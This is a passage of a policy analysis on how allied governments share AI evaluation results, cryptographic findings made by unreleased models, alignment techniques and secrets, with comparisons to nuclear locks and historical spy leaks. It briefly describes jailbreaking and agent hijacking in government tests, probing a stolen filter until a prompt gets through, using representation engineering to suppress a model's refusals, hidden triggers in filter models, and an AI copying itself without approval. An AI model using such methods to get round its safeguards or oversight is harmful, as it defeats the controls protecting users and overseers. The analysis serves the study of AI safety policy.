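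The first joint exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, was a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. It tested the model's academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and tendency to invent facts when summarising a text. In the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and that AI graders sometimes disagreed with human graders.

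The third exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the cybersecurity work. The participants took their tasks from public test sets and focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores. The published accounts of the second and third exercises list nine participants, and the United States is not among them.

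These exercises avoided most of the difficulties of sharing secrets because the models and many of the tasks were already publicly available. But they do help allies interpret secret results. If the language of the prompt or the choice of grader can change a score, an ally that receives only the score cannot tell how much of it comes from the model. Governments can learn more from a single score if they have agreed on methods beforehand.

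### Britain loses and regains early access

AISI has no legal right to see American models. Stan notes that leading companies have voluntarily let it test their models before release since the government founded it in 2023, and that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access.

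The dispute soon spread to other models. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reads the request as covering the models launched that week and counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

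AISI could presumably still use the launched models as any customer can. But it stood to lose access to models before release, when a company can still change them easily, and to the special versions with fewer safeguards.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) and other outlets, the official reason was that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The unnamed official who spoke to Politico added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested earlier models before their release, so either the policy was new or it had previously allowed both governments to test.

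The reason has some merit, because if a new model can find flaws that no earlier model could, American agencies would want to repair their own systems before more people use it. But the British testers were a small group of government staff using hosted models, and the companies could end their access at any time. British and American agencies also run much of the same software, so AISI's reporting a flaw it found would usually help protect both countries.

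The order in which allies test a model also matters. Under the June executive order, companies may give the US government access up to 30 days before wider release. If American testers go first and use most of that time, British testers get the model when the public does, so in practice only Americans test it before release.

The 2025 work is good evidence for having a second tester. CAISI found ways to hijack an agent while AISI was finding weaknesses in biological safeguards, and either institute alone would probably have missed some of what the other found. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is further evidence, because outside bug hunters had found none. A second institute can also publish when the first is under orders not to. A British minister deciding whether to warn hospitals about a model may reasonably want advice from testers who answer to the British government.

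With a second team, more people see dangerous outputs, and the second team may repeat the first team's mistakes if both use the same methods. The first problem is manageable, since AISI can report its most sensitive findings to the company alone. The second is a reason for the teams to divide the work, as they did in 2025.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. According to The Straits Times, American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Neither government has published a reason for the change. The administration dropped the request two days after President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, which may mean the White House was becoming more willing to supervise the companies in general. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as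 White House reverses ban* that Britain was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. After the reversal, AISI again depended on companies sharing their models voluntarily, as it had before September.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Two months later, American companies and the US government had a finding to share that concerned nearly every computer network in the world. Banks, websites and software updates rely on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can use a published key to check a signature or encrypt a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can sign or decrypt. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve fast enough to break it. A large quantum computer could break the two most widely used kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so NIST has issued post-quantum standards based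 on different mathematics to replace them.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered, independently of the other company, that some cryptographic methods now in use online have flaws. These flaws lie in the mathematics on which the methods depend. The post-quantum standards do not share them, and the companies see no immediate danger to the public. Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, perhaps because a date would help a rival guess how strong a model it needs to find the same weaknesses.

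Three days earlier, on December 2, three US cyber agencies publicly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and added that these were not an immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports both announcements, neither of which named a broken algorithm.

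Britain learned more in private. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on December 3 that the NCSC had heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him calling the discovery new and valid. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". That answer fits originator control, though he did not use the term. It is not publicly known whether the NCSC received the mathematics or only a summary.

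Whitehouse's remarks still helped the public, because many people were confusing two findings. On November 30 Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, and the NSA's announcement two days later did not make clear whether it referred to that research. Whitehouse said that it did not, which the companies confirmed only on December 5. So an ally that could not repeat the details was able to correct a misunderstanding that the Americans had not corrected.

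Anthropic handled the lattice research very differently, showing the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers and then publishing them for anyone to check. The cryptographers judged the attack interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. Nobody outside a small circle could assess the secret finding in the same way. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) reports that, with little information available, people online feared that banks and large parts of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the officials, since Anthropic could publish the lattice work because it endangered nothing in current use.

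### How much the warning gave away

The NSA may have revealed part of the secret in its guidance by telling operators what to look for. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who maintains widely used encryption software, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) the same day. He noticed that the NSA had asked operators to list every system using certain algorithms. These included all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, so they covered P-256 and Curve25519, two 256-bit curves that secure much of the internet. They did not include RSA, and the guidance allowed both RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes.

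Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. He also reasoned that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would threaten current systems only if quantum computers had also made great progress, and the NSA mentioned no such progress.

This inference may be wrong. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not call any of the listed algorithms broken, and that none of them had approval for national security systems to begin with, so the list could simply restate an old rule. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects different accounts from other experts. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his firm had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that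 P-256 was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do.

Hostile intelligence services can read the same guidance. If Valsorda is right, they learned within hours which problem to give their own mathematicians and models. The US agencies could hardly have avoided this entirely, because a defender has to know which algorithm is weak to replace it. The agencies could have told operators to replace every older algorithm with equal urgency, which would have hidden the weak one but given nobody a reason to fix the most urgent systems first.

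### What an ally can do with a warning it cannot check

A friendly government outside the Five Eyes that has received only the public warning can still begin the right work. *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), from the American think tank R Street Institute, observes that the defensive steps are the same however urgent the hidden finding is. An operator lists where it uses cryptography, switches off weak options, sets up new certificate authorities (the bodies that vouch for a website's keys), reissues certificates, re-signs software and updates devices.

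The fact alone was useful here because a replacement already existed. Most warnings are harder to act on. A health ministry that hears only that some model can help novices with some dangerous pathogen has no standard remedy to adopt. It needs to know at least which kind of pathogen before it can order tests or vaccines.

Even in the cryptography case, an ally can't decide how fast to move without knowing how well the attack works and how much computing it needs. An attack that takes a government a year of computing per key threatens a few military and diplomatic secrets, while one that takes an afternoon threatens every bank. Whitehouse gave a hint when he said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The published timetables differ widely. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while the NCSC has kept its deadline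 of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority British systems. Either the NCSC knows enough about the attack to be comfortable with that date, or it saw no way to justify a new one in public without revealing more.

Upgrading too fast can cause disruption. The R Street Institute warns that treating "immediate" as an order to finish at once would almost certainly cause outages, and notes that only 16 post-quantum products had the relevant US certification in September. Soghoian fears an upgrade as large as the Y2K upgrade but without the years of planning and testing. An ally that cannot see the evidence might cause such disruption when the threat is years away, or delay upgrading to avoid it when the threat is close.

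The ally also can't work out which secrets it has already lost. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read them later. To decide which of its old cables to treat as compromised, a foreign ministry would need to know which algorithm is weak and how badly.

The recipient of a warning must also consider the motives of whoever sends it. The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it can gain from a weakness that others have not repaired. Soghoian asks whether the agency knew of these flaws before the companies did, and says that only people with access to classified information can answer. In this case the NSA told everyone to move to stronger cryptography, which suggests it was not trying to preserve a secret advantage. An ally could still reasonably wonder whether the agency withholds other warnings.

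Rediscovering the flaw would settle many of these doubts. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. But both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and those safeguards will also hinder an allied government's cryptographers. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* carries a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research at the NSA's request. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding. If they were, an ally would depend on the NSA for future warnings of this kind as well.

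The United States can prove the claim without explaining the method. The ally creates a new pair of keys, hands over the public one and asks for the private one back. A correct answer is very strong evidence that the attack works. If the attack is still too slow for a full-sized key, the ally can send several smaller ones, all beyond the reach of known methods, and see how the time needed grows with size. It could then estimate roughly how long a full-sized key would take to break, which is what it most needs to know for planning. The United States would have to accept that the pattern of times might give a good mathematician a clue to the method.

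## Alignment and safeguard techniques

Allies can also share the methods that make models safe. Everyone is safer if every powerful model is well aligned, but a technique protects people only from the models whose makers use it, so whoever finds a good technique should share it. Many researchers accept some version of this argument, even for rivals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Its contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei.

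### Testing the argument

The claim that aligned models make everyone safer is strongest for accidents, because a model that escaped its developers' control would not stay in the country that built it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of a technique that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval. A state could share such a technique if doing so lowered the risk for everyone and revealed nothing commercially or militarily sensitive.

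The claim is weaker for deliberate harm, because the designers or users whose aims an aligned model pursues may themselves want to hurt people. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI better than people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take power from everyone, but a dictator could count only on an aligned one to carry out a long plan. They think developers could in principle reduce one risk without raising the other, for example by giving a system goals with narrow limits in time and scope. But they conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A government that gives an ally such a technique is therefore trusting the intentions of the ally's current and future governments.

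A technique protects people only where developers use it, which is a reason to promote adoption as much as disclosure. Telling a partner about another technique achieves little if the partner ignores those it already has. Casper and colleagues note that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. For sexual abuse images of children, they describe the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards.

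*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more hopeful, predicting that if one state finds ways to handle the alignment problem and shares them, others will probably adopt them. That seems most likely for techniques that take little away from a model's performance. Researchers call the performance lost through alignment the "alignment tax", and a developer in a hurry may reject a technique if the loss is large. Techniques that improve the model spread easily, but a cautious government also has the most reason to withhold them.

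### A safety method that made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text and often ignored what users asked for. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, then adjusted the language model to give answers the reward model scored highly.

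The resulting model, InstructGPT, was safer in several ways. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, though it was no less biased. It was also much more useful. The contractors preferred its answers to those of a same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

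InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests until the researchers mixed some of the original training back in. This suggests that RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use, which was still very valuable commercially. OpenAI also used RLHF for ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and some critics blame RLHF for the rush of investment that followed. Its defenders answer that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF anyway. The dispute is hard to settle because ChatGPT also had a simple chat page that anyone could use, which may have mattered more than the training.

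RLHF makes models more useful to armies as well as offices. It reduces their tendency to wander off the task or invent facts, faults that make them poor at summarising intelligence reports or planning supplies. The method also works for whatever preferences its users supply. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT mostly to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader human values. Anthropic's researchers similarly warned that constitutional AI, a later method in which a model judges answers against written principles, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems" (quoted in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung).

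In 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. Its tone also shifted after Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with. Ball and Hackemann (2026) report in *Position* that the changes apparently came from Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions a company places before each conversation. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led Grok to praise Hitler. Other companies use system prompts to keep their chatbots polite and safe.

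Ball and Hackemann also describe how China's internet regulator uses refusal training. By 2024 the regulator reportedly required each developer to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers elsewhere train models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions in much the same way.

These cases are good evidence that alignment methods are useful to censors and propagandists, but they do little to support keeping the methods secret, because the basic methods were already public and almost anyone can write a system prompt. Ball and Hackemann themselves want alignment research to continue, with better tests for what a model suppresses. The argument for secrecy is stronger for a new method that few developers could find on their own and that makes a model much more dependable at long, dangerous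 tasks.

### Which areas are safest to share with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues asked how a state could work with a rival on safety without helping it too much. They had the United States and China mainly in mind, and they considered four ways in which cooperation might backfire:

- It might advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide.
- It might help the rival catch up.
- It might expose sensitive information about other technology, such as the weak points of a power grid.
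- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rated four areas of work against these risks.

| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
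| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification here means checking a claim somebody has already made. Investigating what data a developer used to train a model may reveal a great deal, but confirming that it used a dataset it has already named reveals much less. The remaining danger is that inspectors in a data centre observe its security systems, or that a rival builds a flaw into the verification tools so that it can fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

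Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting AI incidents or standards for guarding model weights. They score best because they mostly record common knowledge, which also limits what a partner can learn from them. The main danger is political, since states and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products.

Infrastructure includes software and computing clusters for safety research. A rival could use a shared cluster to train a dangerous model, although its partners might notice. Evaluations score worse than protocols partly because they can reveal how to get the best performance from a model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and that developers later added the instruction to the system prompts of some reasoning models. Testers had also found the instruction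 useful for evaluation.

These ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not weigh the benefits of each area. A historical example supports their view of verification. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists jointly tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests, while their governments kept competing over the weapons themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) uses this example and argues that verification tools favour collaboration because every country gains when all adopt the same ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and includes developing safety techniques among the things states could do together.

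RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical matters with China altogether and instead discuss incident reporting and risk management procedures. That approach is consistent with the high score for protocols but would rule out most joint work on verification tools.

### What changes when the partner is an ally

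Helping a partner catch up is less of a worry when the partner is an ally. Sabotage is also less likely, and close allies already have ways to exchange secrets. Britain and the United States therefore routinely work together on evaluations, although such work looks risky with China.

The risk of advancing AI worldwide is about the same with an allied partner as with a rival. If a joint project publishes a training method that makes every model more capable, the method spreads just as far whether the partner is British or Chinese. Even if the partners keep it secret, working together increases the number of people who could reveal it. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold findings from firms in allied countries. OpenAI, for example, competes with French developers even though France is a US ally.

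The usefulness of each area also differs between rivals and allies. Allies need verification less than rivals, who don't trust each other, but they may still want to check a supplier, for example by confirming that the hosted model they use is the one their own institute tested. An ally with no frontier model of its own can do little with an advanced training method, but it can use incident standards and monitoring tools immediately because it already runs models built by others in its hospitals and ministries.

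### Ranking techniques by what they transfer

Bucknall and colleagues did not rate interpretability, training methods or filters against misuse. The table below applies questions similar to theirs to all five kinds of technique, so most of its entries are judgements rather than findings. The table is ordered roughly from the least capability transferred to the most.

| Technique | Capability it transfers | Knowledge of weaknesses it transfers |
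|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Very little | Some, if inspectors see hardware or learn how to fool a check |
| Evaluation standards | Little, without the prompts that draw out dangerous skills | Little for general rules, more for specific tests |
| Misuse filters | Little | A great deal, if the partner receives the working filter |
| Interpretability | Some, and more as the methods improve | A great deal about the particular model studied |
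| Training methods | The most | Some, since they show which behaviour is only lightly trained |

Partners can share evaluation standards, which are agreed rules for running and reporting tests, without sharing the attacks or test answers. Public testing software such as AISI's Inspect also gives other countries a common way to run tests, and Bucknall and colleagues think such high-level tools probably do not expose sensitive national systems.

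The design of a misuse filter is much safer to share than a working copy. The design shows a partner that a second model should check each answer, and roughly which subjects the filter should cover. An attacker who steals a working copy can try prompts on it privately until one gets through, then use that prompt on the real service. If the supplier hosts the filter instead, it can at least see the failed attempts.

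Casper and colleagues want developers to share filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, but someone could also use such a filter to find and collect that material. The risk is smaller if a trusted group runs the filter and gives partners only the cleaned data.

Representation engineering is a method from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers train a small classifier to recognise the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as honesty. They can then strengthen that pattern while the model runs to make its answers more honest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the same method can make a model less honest or less helpful, and that it requires access to the internal activity, which a hosted service normally keeps from its customers. An ally that only rents a model can therefore do little harm with the method.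 An ally or thief that holds the weights could use it to find and suppress the pattern behind the model's refusals.

Training methods are at the bottom of the table because of RLHF and its successors, but some belong nearer the top. Researchers are trying to make models with public weights "unlearn" dangerous knowledge in a way that is hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues list this as a priority, along with tests of whether further training brings the knowledge back. Such a method makes a partner's model less dangerous and adds little to its capabilities. Sharing the tests requires more care, because a detailed account of how the knowledge came back also shows how to restore it.

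What a partner can do with a technique also depends on the partner's resources. Ball and Hackemann estimate that filtering a model's original training data takes a great deal of computing power and expertise, because the developer must retrain the model from scratch. Changing a model after training takes less, and changing its system prompt takes almost none. A small ally can therefore do little to use or misuse an advanced data-filtering method alone, while nearly everyone can use a simple method of controlling outputs.

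### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links (PALs), locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear warhead without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them in June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, for American warheads assigned to NATO forces. Some of those warheads sat near allied aircraft, and Washington wanted to prevent local commanders and allied pilots from using them without its approval. The locks thus began as a way to share weapons with allies while keeping control of them.

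The Soviet Union was a rival, but an unauthorised Soviet launch would have threatened Americans as much as an unauthorised American one. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, openly discussed the locks on American nuclear weapons in a speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The United States also shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of when states share nuclear safety technology. Both sides gained from preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked.

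Ding argues more broadly that sharing more complex technology takes more trust. A state can describe a simple device and leave the other side to build its own, but a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together closely, and each side risks exposing sensitive information. According to Hatz's summary of the study, such transfers need strong technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, and Ding supports this with cases where American cooperation failed as well as cases where it succeeded. RAND concludes from the same history that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible.

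By the time Pakistan asked for help, the locks, known as permissive action links (PALs), had become more complex. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on a secret programme to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The help included helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Many American nuclear experts also wanted to offer PALs, because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks. The Clinton administration had already decided not to share them with China because of the same concern. The Bush administration decided that legal restrictions prevented the transfer to Pakistan.

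Pakistani officials suspected that American parts in their warheads might contain a secret switch for disabling them. An ally could have the same fear about a safeguard from an American AI company, especially after Washington's directive cut off foreign users in June 2026. The supplier could let the ally inspect the code, as Bucknall and colleagues recommend for verification tools. Inspection works much less well for a filter that is a trained model, because nobody can yet read a network's weights and rule out a hidden trigger.

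Ding's distinction carries over fairly well to AI. A filter outside a model resembles an early PAL, since one developer can explain the idea to another without saying how it trained the model. Methods that shape a model during training are more like the later locks, because to copy them a partner may need to know about the developer's data and training process, and perhaps to work with its engineers. The comparison fits RLHF less well, because RLHF also makes a model better at its work, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful or accurate.

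### The worry that safety encourages deployment

A lock doesn't make a weapon more powerful, but it may make its owner more willing to deploy it. Many people believed that Pakistan kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, partly to protect against theft and accidents. With good locks, its generals might have felt able to keep the weapons assembled and spread them among more bases. Unauthorized use would then have been harder, but more weapons would have been ready to fire in a crisis.

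The American case partly supports this worry, because the locks made it easier for the US government to justify leaving warheads with allied forces. It also partly supports the reply, because Kennedy's memorandum covered weapons already in Europe as well as those still to be sent. For the weapons already there, the realistic alternative was to leave them without locks.

AI developers openly hope that safety will lead to more use. Casper and colleagues write that uncertainty about safety is holding back adoption, and describe more reliable AI agents as a help to innovation as well as a safeguard. Whether greater use cancels the benefit depends partly on how much use grows. If a technique makes failures ten times rarer and a partner responds by using the model five times as much, the expected number of failures halves. If the partner uses it twenty times as much, the number doubles. The risk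 is greater still if the partner also moves the model from office work to jobs where each failure can kill someone, or overestimates how well the technique works.

It also counts only failures. When a government objects to what a partner would do with a working system, fewer failures may make matters worse. The government can judge this partly by asking whether the partner already uses the system and, if not, why. A hospital service that already uses a model to sort patients will probably keep doing so, and a better safeguard will make that use less dangerous. But if an allied army has kept an autonomous weapon out of service only because it misidentifies targets, sharing a technique that fixes this fault will also put the weapon into use.

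## How often shared secrets leak

When a government shares a secret with an ally, more people can leak it. The added risk depends on how often people with access leak secrets. Historians know enough about some old secrets to attempt an estimate, but there are few cases and the estimate is very uncertain.

### A formula for the chance of a leak

Call the yearly leak rate per person L, the number of people with access N, and the number of years T. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of leaks. If leaks happen at random, the chance of having none is exp(−LNT), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

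P = 1 − exp(−LNT)

Suppose each year one person in a thousand leaks, and 100 people keep a secret for five years. The expected number of leaks is 0.001 × 100 × 5 = 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 39%. If an ally adds another 100 equally reliable people, the expected number doubles to 1, but the chance of at least one leak rises only to 63%, because the ally's people will sometimes leak a secret that has already leaked at home.

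The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but spies recruit their friends and relatives, so one leak can make others more likely. If the 0.5 expected leaks in the example always came in groups of five, there would be only 0.1 expected groups, and the chance of any leak would fall from 39% to about 10%, though each group would do more harm than a single leak.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally risky in every year, so a rate measured on one group may be badly wrong for another with different vetting, pay or politics.

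Staff also come and go, so the calculation needs total person-years, not the latest headcount. If 100 people know a secret for one year and 20 of them know it for four more, the total is 180 person-years. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar formula to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay hidden. A reader, nmrqip, pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that Grimes's calculations were wrong wherever the number of people changed over time, though his results for groups of fixed size were unaffected.

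Grimes's leak rate, which The Correspondent gives as about four in a million per person per year, is a poor guide to how often allied secrets leak. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* objects that he had only three cases, one of them the NSA's surveillance programme, and that he seems to have guessed how many people each one involved. Counting employees who never knew the secret makes the rate too low, and leaving out unexposed conspiracies makes it too high. Grimes also studied exposure to the public, whereas a spy usually passes secrets to one foreign government and hopes nobody else finds out.

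### One known spy among nineteen

Nineteen British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Piccolo's *A partnership between countries that endures today* dates their mission from 1943 to 1945. One of the scientists, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb.

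Rounding to 20 people and two years gives 40 person-years. With one spy, that is a rate of 0.025 leaks per person-year. This counts everything Fuchs passed on as one leak, because his meetings with Soviet couriers were not independent of each other.

Historians have identified three American spies at the laboratory: the physicist Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass, and the army engineer Oscar Seborer. The laboratory grew from a few hundred people in 1943 to several thousand in 1945. If the Americans averaged 2,000 over two years, which is a rough guess, there were three spies in 4,000 person-years, or 0.00075 per person-year. The British rate would then be about 33 times higher.

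That comparison depends on who counts as having access. Many of the Americans were clerks, guards and builders who knew little about the bomb, while nearly all the British were scientists central to the work. If only 500 Americans knew anything worth stealing, their rate was 0.003 and the British rate was about eight times higher. The British rate also depends on which teams are counted. Including the British team at Berkeley would lower it, while including the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal would add a second spy, Alan Nunn May.

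A larger difficulty is that one event provides very little information about a rate. When exactly one spy is seen, the usual 95% interval for the expected number of spies runs from 0.025 to 5.6. If the expected number were 0.025, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one spy or more. If it were 5.6, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none.

Dividing both ends by 40 person-years gives a leak rate between 0.0006 and 0.14 per person-year. The chance that a mission of the same size and length would contain a spy therefore ranges from 2.5% to above 99%, which would be of almost no use to a minister deciding whether to send another. The American rate, based on three events, has an interval of roughly 0.00015 to 0.0022, which overlaps the British one.

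The four spy cases still provide a weak test of whether nationality mattered. If British and American staff were equally risky, the chance that at least one of the four spies came from the British Mission was about 4% assuming 2,000 American staff, or about 15% assuming 500. These figures weakly suggest a higher British rate. But people study the British Mission largely because Fuchs was in it, and a group chosen because it included a famous spy will seem riskier than average.

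Fuchs's case also contradicts the assumption that risk grows steadily with time. He began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in Britain in 1941, more than two years before he reached the United States. If one recruit in 40 is already a spy on arrival, a team of 20 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one, however long it works. The risk from such spies therefore depends much more on how many people are admitted than on how long they stay.

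American officials had accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted its scientists. Their own vetting also failed to catch Greenglass, a committed communist who spied for the ring run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Keeping the British out would also have meant losing their scientists' help. According to the laboratory's history, James Tuck, a member of the British mission, suggested the explosive lenses that made the plutonium bomb work.

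### The wider record

Later cases involve a wider range of secrets, and recipients besides the Soviet Union. In the table, the time unnoticed runs roughly from the first known disclosure until investigators identified the person responsible or the leak became public.

| Who | Which partner | What leaked | To whom | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | Britain, working in Canada | Reports on atomic research and small samples of uranium | Soviet military intelligence | Under a year in Canada |
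| The Cambridge spies, including Donald Maclean and Kim Philby | Britain | Diplomatic and intelligence papers, some on atomic policy | Soviet Union | About 16 years for Maclean |
| Geoffrey Prime | Britain | Secrets of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency | Soviet Union | About 14 years |
| John Walker | United States | Settings for the US Navy's cipher machines | Soviet Union | About 17 years |
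| Jeffrey Delisle | Canada | Five Eyes intelligence reports | Russian military intelligence | Over 4 years |
| Edward Snowden | United States | Documents on surveillance by the NSA and its partners | Journalists | Under a year |
| Jack Teixeira | United States | Pentagon intelligence, much of it on the war in Ukraine | Users of the chat service Discord | About a year |

Three of the cases in the table are American, three are British and one is Canadian. The table leaves out Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who each sold secrets to Moscow for years, so a longer list would put the United States well ahead. By simple count, then, its partners have not leaked more than the United States, which supplied most of the secrets.

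The rate per person could still be higher among the partners, because far fewer of their people had access. About four million Americans hold a security clearance, many times the number in Canada. But most of them never see any particular shared secret, and governments do not publish how many people do, so nobody outside government can calculate leak rates from the table.

The risk of a leak also depends on which country is sharing. Snowden took many documents that belonged to GCHQ, so for Britain the leak came from its American partner. A small country that shares secrets with a large ally is trusting a very large number of people. AISI will be doing the same when it sends its own findings to Washington.

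The people best placed to watch these leakers caught few of them. A Soviet defector in Ottawa exposed Nunn May. Walker's former wife reported him. Prime came under suspicion as a spy only after police arrested him for assaulting children. Teixeira's supervisors warned him about his handling of secret material but let him keep his access to it.

Allies have found some of the spies in each other's ranks. American codebreakers reading old Soviet messages found evidence that led to both Fuchs and Maclean, and the FBI alerted Canada to Delisle. Adding a partner therefore adds people who may leak, but also a counter-intelligence service that may detect leaks. Detection usually comes late, and it cannot recover what the spy has already handed over.

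### Leaks that nobody has noticed

Every rate based on known spies is too low if some spies were never found. If only half of all leaks are discovered, the true rate is twice the measured one. Comparing partners by their measured rates is valid only if they are equally likely to discover a leak, and they probably aren't.

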